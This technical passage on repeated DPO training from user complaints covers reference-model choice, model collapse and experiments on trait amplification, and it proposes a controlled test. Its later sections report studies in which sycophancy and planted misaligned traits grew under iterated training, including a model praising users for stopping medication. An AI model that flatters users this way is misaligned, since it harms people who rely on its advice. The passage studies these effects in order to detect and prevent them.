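Developers should also take these measurements on pairs held out of training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the chosen responses lost probability there too, so displacement isn't limited to the training examples.

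A drop in the chosen responses' probability doesn't show whether the new responses are better or worse. To find out, developers have to save copies of the model during training, have each copy answer the same prompts, and read the answers. The loss will look fine even if the summaries are getting shorter but more of them contain a reopening date that isn't in the council report.

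## Repeating the procedure without losing variety

Developers often run the procedure more than once. Users complain about the newly trained model, a model writes new replacements, and training continues on the new pairs. Each round can fix remaining faults, but it can also reinforce earlier mistakes. The model may also end up with only one way of answering each request.

### Which reference model the next round uses

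In the simplest case, the current model writes both responses in every pair. The rejected response is one that users flagged, and the chosen response is a fresh sample that no judge screens. The current model's probability of writing a given response affects both sides equally and cancels out, as in the one-round calculation. In every round, DPO therefore multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $f(y)^{-1/\beta}$, where $f(y)$ is the flag rate, so the result depends on which model serves as the reference.

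Suppose the developers replace the reference model after each round with the model they have just trained. The multiplications then pile up, and starting from an original model $\pi_0$, the target after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,f(y)^{-T/\beta}$$

If the original model remains the reference, every round has the same target, $\pi_0(y)\,f(y)^{-1/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1. The table continues the example of the three kinds of bridge summary, with flag rates of 40%, 10% and 20%, at β = 1.

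| | Full page | Short, invented date | Short, accurate | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| Round 1, either reference | 24% | 57% | 19% | 19% |
| Round 2, reference replaced | 8% | 79% | 13% | 14% |
| Round 3, reference replaced | 2% | 90% | 8% | 11% |
| Rounds 2 and 3, original kept | 24% | 57% | 19% | 19% |

When the reference is replaced, complaints fall by more than half in three rounds, but the share of summaries with an invented date triples. A developer who looked only at the complaint rate would see steady progress.

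The number of rounds, $T$, and β affect the target only through $T/\beta$, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.1. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, use a fixed base model as the reference in their theory but note that practical methods can use the previous round's model instead.

Keeping the original reference helps less if the developers reuse old complaints about another chatbot. In the earlier example, the original model apologised in 40% of its responses and the old chatbot in 10%, and one round at β = 1 raised the model's rate to 80%. In the second round, 80% of the replacements apologise, but still only 10% of the rejected responses do. Even with the original reference, the target rises to 96%. DRIFT takes its rejected responses from ChatGPT, so its rounds could widen a difference in style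 in the same way.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation makes three assumptions that are not quite true: flag rates stay the same, each round reaches its target, and there are enough samples to estimate the rates.

Flag rates could improve. After enough people have turned up at a closed bridge, users might start checking dates and flag half of the summaries with an invented one, up from 10%. If this happens after three rounds of replacing the reference, the fourth round lowers the share of summaries with an invented date only from 90% to 81%. With the original reference, the new flag rates immediately give a target of 21%, because the old rates did not affect the reference model.

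Users' preferences could also change for the worse as they get used to what the model writes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, using an image generator and simulated users whose tastes moved slightly towards the generator's average output each round. The researchers retrained the generator on the images these users selected. When the users began with a taste for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began with a taste for cats, cats came to dominate instead. The starting preferences were extreme, so the experiment mostly shows how strongly selection can narrow a model's output. Changing how fast tastes drifted made little difference.

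Real training also stops short of the target. With a replaced reference, stopping short slows the drift, but later rounds continue from wherever the last one stopped. With the original reference, a second round may be worth running to get closer to the target. It also gives users new responses to judge, including kinds the original model rarely wrote, so the developers learn more about how often users flag them.

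Small errors in the flag rates also compound over rounds. People might flag one of two equally common responses 10% of the time and the other 10.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten rounds at β = 0.1, with the reference replaced each round, the first response would be about 130 times as common as the second.

### When people select the outputs they like

Most of the theory of repeated training on a model's own output concerns selection. A model produces several candidates, a person picks one, and the developers train the next model to imitate the picks. Image generators often work this way, with users choosing one of four pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assumed that people choose among $K$ candidates according to a fixed reward $r(y)$, by the same kind of rule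 that reward models use. With very many candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds the model is

$$p_t(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

which is also the result of ordinary RLHF with β set to $1/t$. The formula for repeated complaints has the same form, with a reward of $-\log f(y)/\beta$. Repeating either procedure is therefore much like running it once with a weaker restraint.

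For any number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ are the average and the variance over the outputs of round $t$, and $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model's outputs can earn. The average reward keeps rising as long as some outputs earn more than others. Eventually it reaches $r_*$ and the variance falls to zero, so every remaining output has the same reward. The guaranteed improvement shrinks with the variance, and later rounds tend to gain less.

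The outputs that remain can still differ, because any that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. But a tie is unlikely with real preferences, and selection can narrow a model even when the reward has nothing to do with variety. Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small pictures per round and kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. The ten kinds of picture started out about equally common, but their proportions became steadily more uneven, presumably because some kinds are easier to classify than others.

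Adding old data to each round changed this. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real photographs, the ten kinds stayed about equally common, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

Disagreement among users does not by itself prevent the narrowing. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) let people's tastes vary at random around a common reward and found that the model still converges on the outputs with the highest average appeal. Without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can also change which outputs the model converges on.

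With reference data, the process provably has a single stable endpoint if the reference share of the training data exceeds $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates people choose among. This threshold is half for two candidates and three-quarters for four. Nobody has shown whether a smaller share is enough when the number of candidates is limited. When the number is very large, any positive share can be enough if the starting model sometimes produces the output people like best.

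Repeating the procedure can lead to a stable endpoint that is worse than the starting point. In the bridge example, 30% of the original model's summaries have an invented date. If each kind of summary is weighted by one over its flag rate, the large-$K$ formula gives an endpoint where that share is 54% when half of each round's training data comes from the original model, and 33% when 90% does. Keeping more of the original model's data therefore limits the damage, but it also limits how far useful complaints about length can change the model.

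Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, found conditions under which variety survives without any old data. They assume two groups with consistent but different tastes, where one group chooses a fixed share $q$ of the training examples and the other chooses the rest. Each group keeps supplying examples of what it likes, so neither style disappears. Zhao and colleagues instead give each candidate its own random variation in appeal, which averages out over many choices.

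The result depends on how much each group likes the other's favourites. In WildChat, 36.0% of users favoured concise responses and 49.9% favoured expansive ones, so $q$ is about 42% for concise responses. If each group chooses its own style 95% of the time in a direct comparison, the bounds that Falahati and colleagues proved put the eventual share of concise responses between 39% and 44%. If the groups' tastes overlap more, the bounds widen until they no longer rule out the loss of one style. The proof also requires that the two groups' combined choices make every other kind of output less common.

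Pooled complaints do not provide this protection, because the flag rate averages the two groups. Developers could reserve a fixed share of pairs for each group, or include the user's preference in the prompt, as RLHI did. However, the proof covers imitation, not DPO.

### When selection backfires

When a model learns partly from another model's output, it can get worse by its own users' standards if its developers add more human selection. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) trained two image generators on mixtures of real pictures and pictures selected from both generators. One generator's simulated users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. Each round used 8,000 pictures per generator, half of them real. The researchers then gave the first generator 2,000 extra selected pictures per round.

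The extra pictures helped as long as they made up no more than 30% of the first generator's synthetic data, but a larger share lowered its score. Some of them reflected the other users' preference for cool colours, so more selection trained the generator further in the wrong direction. The same could happen to a developer who has an outside model write replacements, if that model has learned from users with different wishes. However, the test used colours and simulated preferences, and the threshold would be different for text.

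A judge retrained in each round can cause a similar problem. Gauthier and colleagues analysed RLHF in which the reward model is trained on the latest chat model's outputs. Training moves the chat model towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and these outputs then dominate the reward model's next training set. They show that retraining can reinforce the error instead of correcting it, especially when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. They reduced the problem by adding a penalty for outputs that would shift the reward model in the chat model's favour, and tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge for replacements would need the same caution, because if nearly all of the new summaries contain an invented date, comparisons between them will seldom train the judge to prefer a summary without one.

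### Selecting good outputs and flagging bad ones

In the loop Ferbach and colleagues studied, the model never trains on rejected outputs. With complaints, the simplest equivalent would be to discard the flagged responses and train the model to imitate the rest. Each round would then multiply a response's probability by $1-f(y)$ instead of $f(y)^{-1/\beta}$.

When flags are uncommon, imitation changes the shares much less than DPO does. For the three bridge summaries, discarding flagged responses multiplies their shares by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 before rescaling. After three rounds, 51% of the summaries have an invented date, compared with 90% for DPO at β = 1 with a replaced reference. The share of accurate summaries rises from 20% to 24%, while DPO cuts it to 8%. For two responses with flag rates of 1% and 2%, imitation changes the odds by about 1% per round, while DPO at β = 1 doubles them.

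Choosing the best of $K$ candidates is stronger than discarding the flagged ones, but it also has a limit, since no response can become more than $K$ times as common in a round. DPO has no such limit, because it gives a very large weight to a response that people almost never flag.

Selection favours the responses people like most, while flagging favours those they object to least, which could be bland or evasive. If people flag neither a lively summary nor a dull one, both survive, whereas people choosing the better of the two would gradually remove the dull one. Flagging could therefore preserve more variety when many responses are equally unobjectionable. The developers lose this advantage once they add a judge that picks the best of ten replacements, because that reintroduces selection.

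### What happens without any selection

Variety can also disappear by chance. Suppose a model gives a particular response with probability 0.001, and the developers train the next model on 1,000 samples. The probability that the response is missing is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model learns only from those samples and reproduces their frequencies exactly, a missing response cannot return. In the other 63% of cases, the response appears at least once, and the next model writes it about as often as it appeared. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds, 63% after three and 73% after five. Larger samples make this response less likely to disappear, but rarer ones can still be lost. With 20,000 samples, a response with a probability of 1 in 20,000 also has a 37% chance of being missing.

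This loss doesn't show up in the average over many runs, because a response that vanishes in most runs becomes more common in a few, which keeps its average probability at 0.001. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should examine single runs, since developers of large models rarely have more than one.

Shumailov and colleagues made such losses widely known as model collapse, in a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses rare kinds of data, from a late stage, in which it blends different kinds and its output no longer resembles the original data. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each successive model on the previous one's output.

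Whether that model collapsed depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that its error on real text rose at first, then settled at a perplexity 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also began to write some text that it would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues counted these new errors as collapse, but the model did not collapse under a definition that requires the error to keep growing.

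Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including a large rise in error, any rise in error, a loss of variance, the loss of rare data and a change in how much a model gains from more data. Some alarming results depend on one of the stricter definitions. For instance, *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical finding that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That would be a serious problem for a company training a model from scratch, but the model would not necessarily get worse from one round to the next.

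### Replacing data or adding to it

In many early experiments, researchers discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much this mattered by training small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for training the next model. Error on the original stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to everything they already had.

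The second version also gave each model more text. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers let the synthetic dataset grow by the same amount while still discarding the original stories. The error rose more slowly but still rose. They also use a simple mathematical model to show why the original data helps. Each round adds about the same amount of error when data is replaced, but when data accumulates, the error added in round $i$ shrinks in proportion to $1/i^2$, so the total stays below a fixed limit.

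With one kind of image generator, keeping the old data only slowed the rise in error. The generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses but kept broad differences such as gender. Rarer features can therefore disappear while the average error still looks acceptable.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its sources are stable, but it collapses if its data can be traced back to a model that has no stable source. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three causes of collapse from the work of Shumailov and colleagues: too few samples, a model that cannot represent the data, and training that fails to find the best fit. More samples would remove the first cause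 but not the other two.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) suggests that a mundane software fault caused some of the fastest losses of variety. Liu and Han studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Developers often fix its random seed, the number that determines its random choices, so that they can repeat an experiment. If they use the same seed for every request in a batch, each request gets the same random numbers, which favor the same words at the same positions in unrelated answers. Training on these answers makes those words more likely, and using the same seed in the next round boosts them again.

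Liu and Han ran two nearly identical experiments with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, training it in each round on 2,100 of its own texts. The share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds when every round used the same seed. It was still 0.95 with a new seed in each round, and 0.999 with a separate seed for each request. Seven models from five families lost variety quickly with the repeated seed and kept it with separate seeds.

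Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models that Liu and Han tested became incoherent within three rounds, while the other five changed slowly. The fast repetition also did not appear at a sampling temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes a model choose likely words more often. A separate seed for each request is an easy precaution for developers who sample replacements in batches.

### What carries over to preference training

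The results on selection carry over best, because repeated DPO and repeated selection follow formulas of the same form. The risk of losing a rare response by chance carries over less directly. In the collapse experiments, the next model learned its frequencies from the sampled text. DPO starts from a model that has already learned from human writing, and in the ideal case a response missing from the pairs keeps its reference probability, so a single unlucky sample does not erase it.

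The datasets are also far smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a collection of 470 million tokens, while 20,000 replacements of 200 tokens each total only 4 million tokens. A small dataset changes a model less if training is short, but it also represents rare responses badly. Real training can also lower the probability of good responses that appear in no pair.

New complaints add information from outside the loop, which the simplest collapse experiments lacked. But people can only complain about what the model writes. If accurate bridge summaries fall to 0.1% of responses, a batch of 1,000 may well contain none, and complaints about the other responses will not show what an accurate one should look like.

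The benefit of accumulating data carries over only partly. Suppose the developers keep all the preference pairs from earlier rounds and train on them together with the new ones. If flag rates are stable and both responses in each pair come from that round's model, response $a$ beats response $b$ with odds of $f(b)/f(a)$ in both old and new pairs. Pooling the pairs therefore changes neither the odds nor the target. If the developers replace the reference model each round, the model keeps drifting at the same rate, whereas keeping the original reference holds the target in place. The old pairs are still useful because they contain responses that the current model no longer writes, and because more pairs reduce the effect of chance.

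### Choosing the settings for repeated rounds

The original model is the safer default reference. It keeps the target from moving when nothing new has been learned, and lets the model recover when flag rates change. Developers who want to replace the reference can compensate by raising β in proportion to the number of rounds. Three rounds at β = 0.3 have the same target as one round at β = 0.1, if flag rates stay the same. With either reference, both responses in each new pair should come from the current model where possible.

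Developers can use old data to protect variety by training the model to imitate some of the original model's responses, or human-written ones, alongside DPO. This pulls the model towards those responses, much as the reference data does in the theory. Human-written responses can also contain things that the model never writes. Comparisons by human readers who have checked the facts have a different benefit, because they can favour the accurate summary over the one with an invented date, which the complaints fail to do.

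Which old data is kept may matter more than how much. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten kinds of picture to keep a share of at least 8% each. When half of the training data was an even mixture of real pictures, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When only a third was real but the researchers had chosen pictures to protect the four kinds, they ended at 8.4% to 11.3%. The cost was slightly higher because the researchers had assigned high prices to the protected kinds. For the summaries, this would mean keeping a modest supply of good responses that might otherwise disappear, such as those stating that no reopening date is known.

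No single measure of variety is enough. Liu and Han used the first five in this table. Ferbach and colleagues tracked the last one for their pictures, as did Wei and colleagues.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unique four-word sequences | Repeated phrases | Incoherent text, which can score very well |
| Self-BLEU, the word overlap between samples | Responses that copy one another | The same content in different words |
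| Perplexity under a fixed outside model | Incoherent text | Fluent text that has become repetitive |
| Shift in the average embedding, a numerical summary of meaning | A change of subject or style | Narrowing around the same average |
| Share of responses with the same first three words | Stock openings | Repetition later in the response |
| Share of each kind of response | Which kinds are gaining or disappearing | Kinds that nobody thought to count |

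These measurements should compare several responses to the same prompt as well as responses to different prompts, because a model that always gives the same summary of the council report can still look varied across a thousand reports. Less variety is sometimes an improvement. The developers want the model to stop writing page-long summaries when users ask for three sentences, so they need to know which responses it no longer gives.

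Developers should save the model after each round and have readers compare it blind with both the previous version and the original, and check its facts. Developers should stop when readers no longer prefer the new version by more than the margin of error, when factual mistakes become more common, or when useful kinds of response start to disappear. A falling complaint rate is not a reason to continue. In the example, it drops by eight points in the first round, five in the second and two in the third, while invented dates become more common each time.

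## Testing whether the model's own traits grow

In the idealised calculations, a habit that is slightly more common among the replacements than among the flagged responses can take over a model in a few rounds. But in experiments where each model only imitates random samples of its predecessor's writing, traits mostly persist or fade. They grow more reliably when something in each round favours one kind of output over another, as preference pairs are designed to do.

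### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They trained a seed model on a small set of examples of a trait, had it write new training data, trained the next model on that data, and repeated the process for several cycles. They did this separately for each of seven traits.

| Trait | Typical behaviour |
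|---|---|
| Bliss | Effusive, mystical language about spirals and flames |
| Lucky | Superstitious optimism |
| Hopelessness | Tells the user that a coin flip would be more reliable than its advice |
| Sycophancy | Praises a plan to replace all one's books with rocks |
| Misanthropy | Contempt for human nature |
| Misalignment | Recommends putting a whole bonus into one start-up |
| NVIDIA bear | Warns against buying the company's shares |

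GPT-4o-mini scored each model from 1 to 100 on its answers to 12 everyday questions per trait. A run counted as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model. Roe and colleagues chose this threshold to stay above the noise in the scoring. With this threshold, a trait could grow by 14 points without counting, and a run whose seed model scored above 85 could never count.

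In the supervised tests, each cycle restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the latest model's answers. Most traits faded or stayed level. Bliss held steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in other runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Where traits did grow, the growth was sensitive to small changes in the setup. For example, the lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when it had learned from 26.

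The researchers repeated some of the supervised runs with new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, traits grew in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model as well, traits grew in only 1 of 170 runs, partly because the trait was hard to plant again. For hopelessness, 14 examples were just enough to push the seed model's score past 5, while 16 pushed it past 40, so small random differences in training could leave no trait to amplify.

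In the document tests, each model continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and the next model trained on those continuations. The three traits that made sense in this format grew in 12 of 270 trials across four models. Misalignment grew in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

When a trait grew in these two settings, the model's writing usually deteriorated. The luckiest models wrote almost nothing but emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, because such a model is of little use. Sycophancy was an exception in some runs, where the model stayed superficially fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

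### Preference training

Roe and colleagues tested DPO with four of the traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They planted each trait with 100 pairs. In every later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, as if users always preferred the newest version.

When each cycle continued training the model from the previous cycle, traits grew reliably. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle. In the early cycles, the scores for lucky and bliss were close to the initial model's, so a developer who checked after one cycle could have concluded that these traits weren't growing.

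According to the judge, the text degraded less than in the other settings. But the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth cycle, and the bliss model eventually wrote strings of tiny sentences such as "Let it pass." The text became much less coherent in three of the lucky runs, all with β at 0.05 or lower and at least 120 pairs per cycle. In the other lucky runs, the model had more plausible ways to continue a sentence than before, so the trait was not just one memorised phrase.

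When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification requires continued training. Their other results suggest that amplification also requires the contrast with older responses, because continued training on documents produced no clear growth. Supervised training for hopelessness gave similar results whether each cycle continued or restarted.

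### What the formula predicts

The target formula predicts growth in both versions of the DPO experiment. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial model and $\pi_j$ the model after cycle $j$, and define the log-ratio

$$R_j(y) = \log\frac{\pi_j(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which measures how much more likely response $y$ has become since the start. In the next cycle, the chosen responses come from $\pi_j$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_0$, so $\log(p/q)$ equals $R_j$. DPO's target adds $R_j/\beta$ to the log-probabilities of the reference model. In these experiments, the reference was whichever model the cycle started from. Leaving out the normalising constant, this gives

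$$R_{j+1} = \Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)R_j \;\text{ (continued)}, \qquad R_{j+1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,R_j \;\text{ (restarted)}$$

At β = 0.1, the log-ratio grows by a factor of 11 per continued cycle and 10 per restarted cycle. Even at 0.4, the highest β that Roe and colleagues tried, the factors are 3.5 and 2.5. Suppose a trait appears in 20% of the initial model's responses and 25% of the seed model's, and the two models differ in no other way. At β = 0.4, two continued cycles should raise its frequency to 89%, and two restarted cycles to 60%. Under the formula, restarting prevents growth only if β is at least 1.

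The difference probably arose because training stopped far short of the target. Each cycle went through 40 to 160 pairs once, two at a time, so the model received only 20 to 80 small updates. Suppose these updates cover 5% of the distance to the target. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio then grows by half in each continued cycle, since $1 + 0.05/0.1 = 1.5$, but halves in each restarted cycle, since $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$. Continued training keeps the progress from earlier cycles. A restarted model loses that progress, so it can only overtake its predecessor if one cycle moves it further than the predecessor had moved.

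This would also explain the one exception among the restarted runs. When the researchers used a constant learning rate and a much larger dataset in each cycle, the lucky trait grew somewhat but stopped growing after the second cycle. The seed model had trained on only 100 pairs, so a longer second cycle could raise the trait above its level in the seed model. Later cycles weren't longer than the second, so they lacked this advantage.

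Nobody has trained the restarted version close to its target, so it is still an inference that finite training explains why the trait falls short of the prediction. Raising the learning rate as much as thirtyfold mostly made the restarted models incoherent, and the trait grew little. Longer training might therefore also make a model incoherent before the trait gets near the predicted level.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since restarting reset both the model's weights and the reference model. A useful test would continue from the latest weights but keep the initial model as the reference. This test would have the same target as the restarted runs, but its short cycles could add up, so it might show growth that the restarted runs were too short to reach.

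### What complaints could change

None of the pairs in these experiments contained a human flag. An automatic rule marked the newest response as the winner, and it kept rewarding the bliss model even when the model told lonely users that "the Spiral sees all", which real users would presumably have complained about.

If people flag the current model's own responses and the same model writes the replacements, there is no contrast between new and old, and only the flags affect the trait. If the rejected responses come from an older model, as in DRIFT, the contrast remains, and the flags have to offset it. In the example where the trait has risen from 20% to 25%, people would have to flag old responses with the trait 1.33 times as often as those without it to stop the next continued cycle from adding to it. Once the trait has reached 50%, the ratio would have to be four.

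Even when people complain more about a trait, it can still grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for a trait to become more common when a model trains on a reward. For flagged responses and unscreened fresh replacements, the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[f(y)^{-1/\beta} \mid \text{trait}\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[f(y)^{-1/\beta} \mid \text{no trait}\big]$$

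where each side is an average over the reference model's responses. A few responses that people hardly ever flag can dominate the average.

For example, suppose 30% of a model's responses contain flattery. Nine in ten of these are crude, and people flag them 20% of the time. The rest are subtle, and people flag them 2% of the time. People flag responses without flattery 10% of the time. On average, flattery nearly doubles the chance that a response is flagged. At β = 1, the share of flattering responses falls slightly, to 29%. At β = 0.5, it rises to 54%, because subtle flattery gains more share than crude flattery loses.

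In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing with a user's false belief often earned a higher reward, and that this predicted whether training made a model more sycophantic. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Developers could use a similar penalty for other traits if they can recognise the trait in a response.

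The people who complain may also change as the model changes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, point out that a group the model serves badly may supply less data for the next round. If users who dislike flattery leave, for example, the next round will contain fewer complaints about it.

### Experiments where traits grew

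In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that political bias grew steadily in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model then wrote new articles by continuing passages from the originals, the next model was trained on those, and the process continued for ten generations. A classifier labelled each article's political lean.

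Before this training, GPT-2 already wrote right-leaning text 46.8% of the time and left-leaning text only about 5% of the time. After training on the balanced articles, the right-leaning share rose to 53.7%. It peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then stabilised. The writing also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by the tenth generation.

Mixing 10% of the real articles into each generation kept the text readable and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9%. Another version began with centrist articles only. Mixing in real articles again protected the quality, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. A trait can therefore grow without the text becoming unreadable. This is a weak test of whether real data reduces bias, though, because the added articles were all centrist too.

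The researchers also found that, of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the political lean and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality. They take the small overlap of 389 neurons as evidence that the two changes have separate causes. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 364, so the two groups look unrelated. However, a correlation can't show which neurons caused either change.

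Two features of the design made growth more likely than in the supervised tests by Roe and colleagues. First, GPT-2 wrote its articles without random sampling. If a model slightly prefers one phrase to another, random sampling keeps both in the training data, but always taking the most likely option drops the other. Second, GPT-2 had its political lean from the start, whereas Roe and colleagues planted traits that the initial model mostly lacked. Restarting from the initial model pulls a planted trait back towards its low starting level, but it would not remove a habit that model already had. The habits of a model that writes replacements are usually present from the start, so the decay of planted traits is only limited reassurance.

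*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of this process, adapted from a model of how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner starts with the same prior beliefs, updates them on its predecessor's examples, chooses the most probable hypothesis and writes new examples from it. After enough generations, the chain converges on a hypothesis that the shared prior favours. The proof depends on the learner choosing the most probable hypothesis, which is closer to generating text deterministically than to sampling it at random.

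Ren and colleagues also tested DPO on Llama 2 7B. Another model acted as judge, choosing the most and least helpful of several fresh responses. The responses grew steadily longer and became much longer than those from ordinary RLHF. Telling the judge that it preferred concise answers slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a stronger version of the instruction made the answers less helpful. A developer who knows which trait to watch for can therefore counteract it by changing the judge's instructions.

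A model can also become more biased without any training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate text, criticise their translations and revise them up to ten times, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher than the current version. Self-bias here means the model's score minus a human's, on a 25-point scale. For 50 translations from Yoruba, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while one human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations.

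Xu and colleagues never updated the models' weights, though Roe and colleagues cite their finding as a training result. The scores rose because each step kept whatever the model overrated. The same selection would occur if a model revised its replacements several times before training, and training could then build the result into the weights. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for sycophancy, which increased when agents had to reconsider or refine their work in response to feedback.

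| Experiment | What favoured some outputs over others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised | Nothing deliberate | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | Nothing deliberate | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO, continued | Newest model preferred to the initial one | Reliable growth |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO, restarted | The same | Mostly no growth |
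| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 | Deterministic writing | Political lean grew |
| Ren and colleagues, DPO | A judge's choice of best and worst | Responses grew longer |
| Xu and colleagues, no training | The model's own scores | Self-bias grew |

Every case of reliable growth involves some selection, but this doesn't prove that selection is necessary. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own writing. Using 50,000 passages per generation slowed the growth of biases but didn't eliminate it.

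### A test with a control run

Developers using complaints need to know whether a trait grew and, if so, whether the complaints caused it, so they should measure it before and after training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of several open models and found that much of it was in place before preference training, which often had little further effect. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints and found that biases appeared early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. Both studied ordinary training pipelines, not repeated rounds of complaints, but they show how easily a developer could blame the complaints for a trait the model already had.

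The following procedure is a proposal. Researchers already score traits with model judges and repeat runs with new random seeds. Liu and colleagues compared replacements for flagged responses with replacements for random ones, but they measured benchmark scores. No published study seems to have used such a control to test whether human flags make traits grow.

1. Before training, the developers list the traits they care about and decide how to score each one. They include a harmless trait that has no reason to change, such as the use of semicolons, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
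2. They score the traits in the flagged responses, in the replacements and in fresh samples from the current model. Whoever does the scoring should not know which set a response came from, and people should check a sample of any model's scores.
3. They train one model on the real pairs. For the control, they keep every prompt and replacement but swap the flagged response for a randomly chosen response to the same prompt, written by the same model. All other settings stay the same.
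4. They train each version at least three times with different random seeds, then score fresh responses from every trained model.
5. If they plan to repeat the procedure in production, they test at least four rounds, because growth may not be visible after the first.

The control keeps the writer's habits and the judge's tastes in the training data and removes only the pattern in what people flagged. If the flagged responses came from an older chatbot, the random ones must come from that chatbot too. Otherwise, the control would also remove the difference in style between the two models. The complaints can still affect the control if the writer read them. To measure that effect, the developers would need a third version, with replacements written from the original request alone.

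Suppose the developers are worried about flattery. They find it in 20% of the current model's fresh responses, 16% of the flagged responses and 25% of the replacements. So people flagged flattering responses about three-quarters as often as other responses. At β = 1, the target is 30% for the real pairs and 25% for the control. At β = 0.1, the targets are 99% and 82%, but a short training run should end well below those.

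They train at β = 0.1 and get these results:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 20% |
| Control, random responses rejected | 24% | 26% | 28% | 26% |
| Real pairs, flagged responses rejected | 31% | 33% | 35% | 33% |

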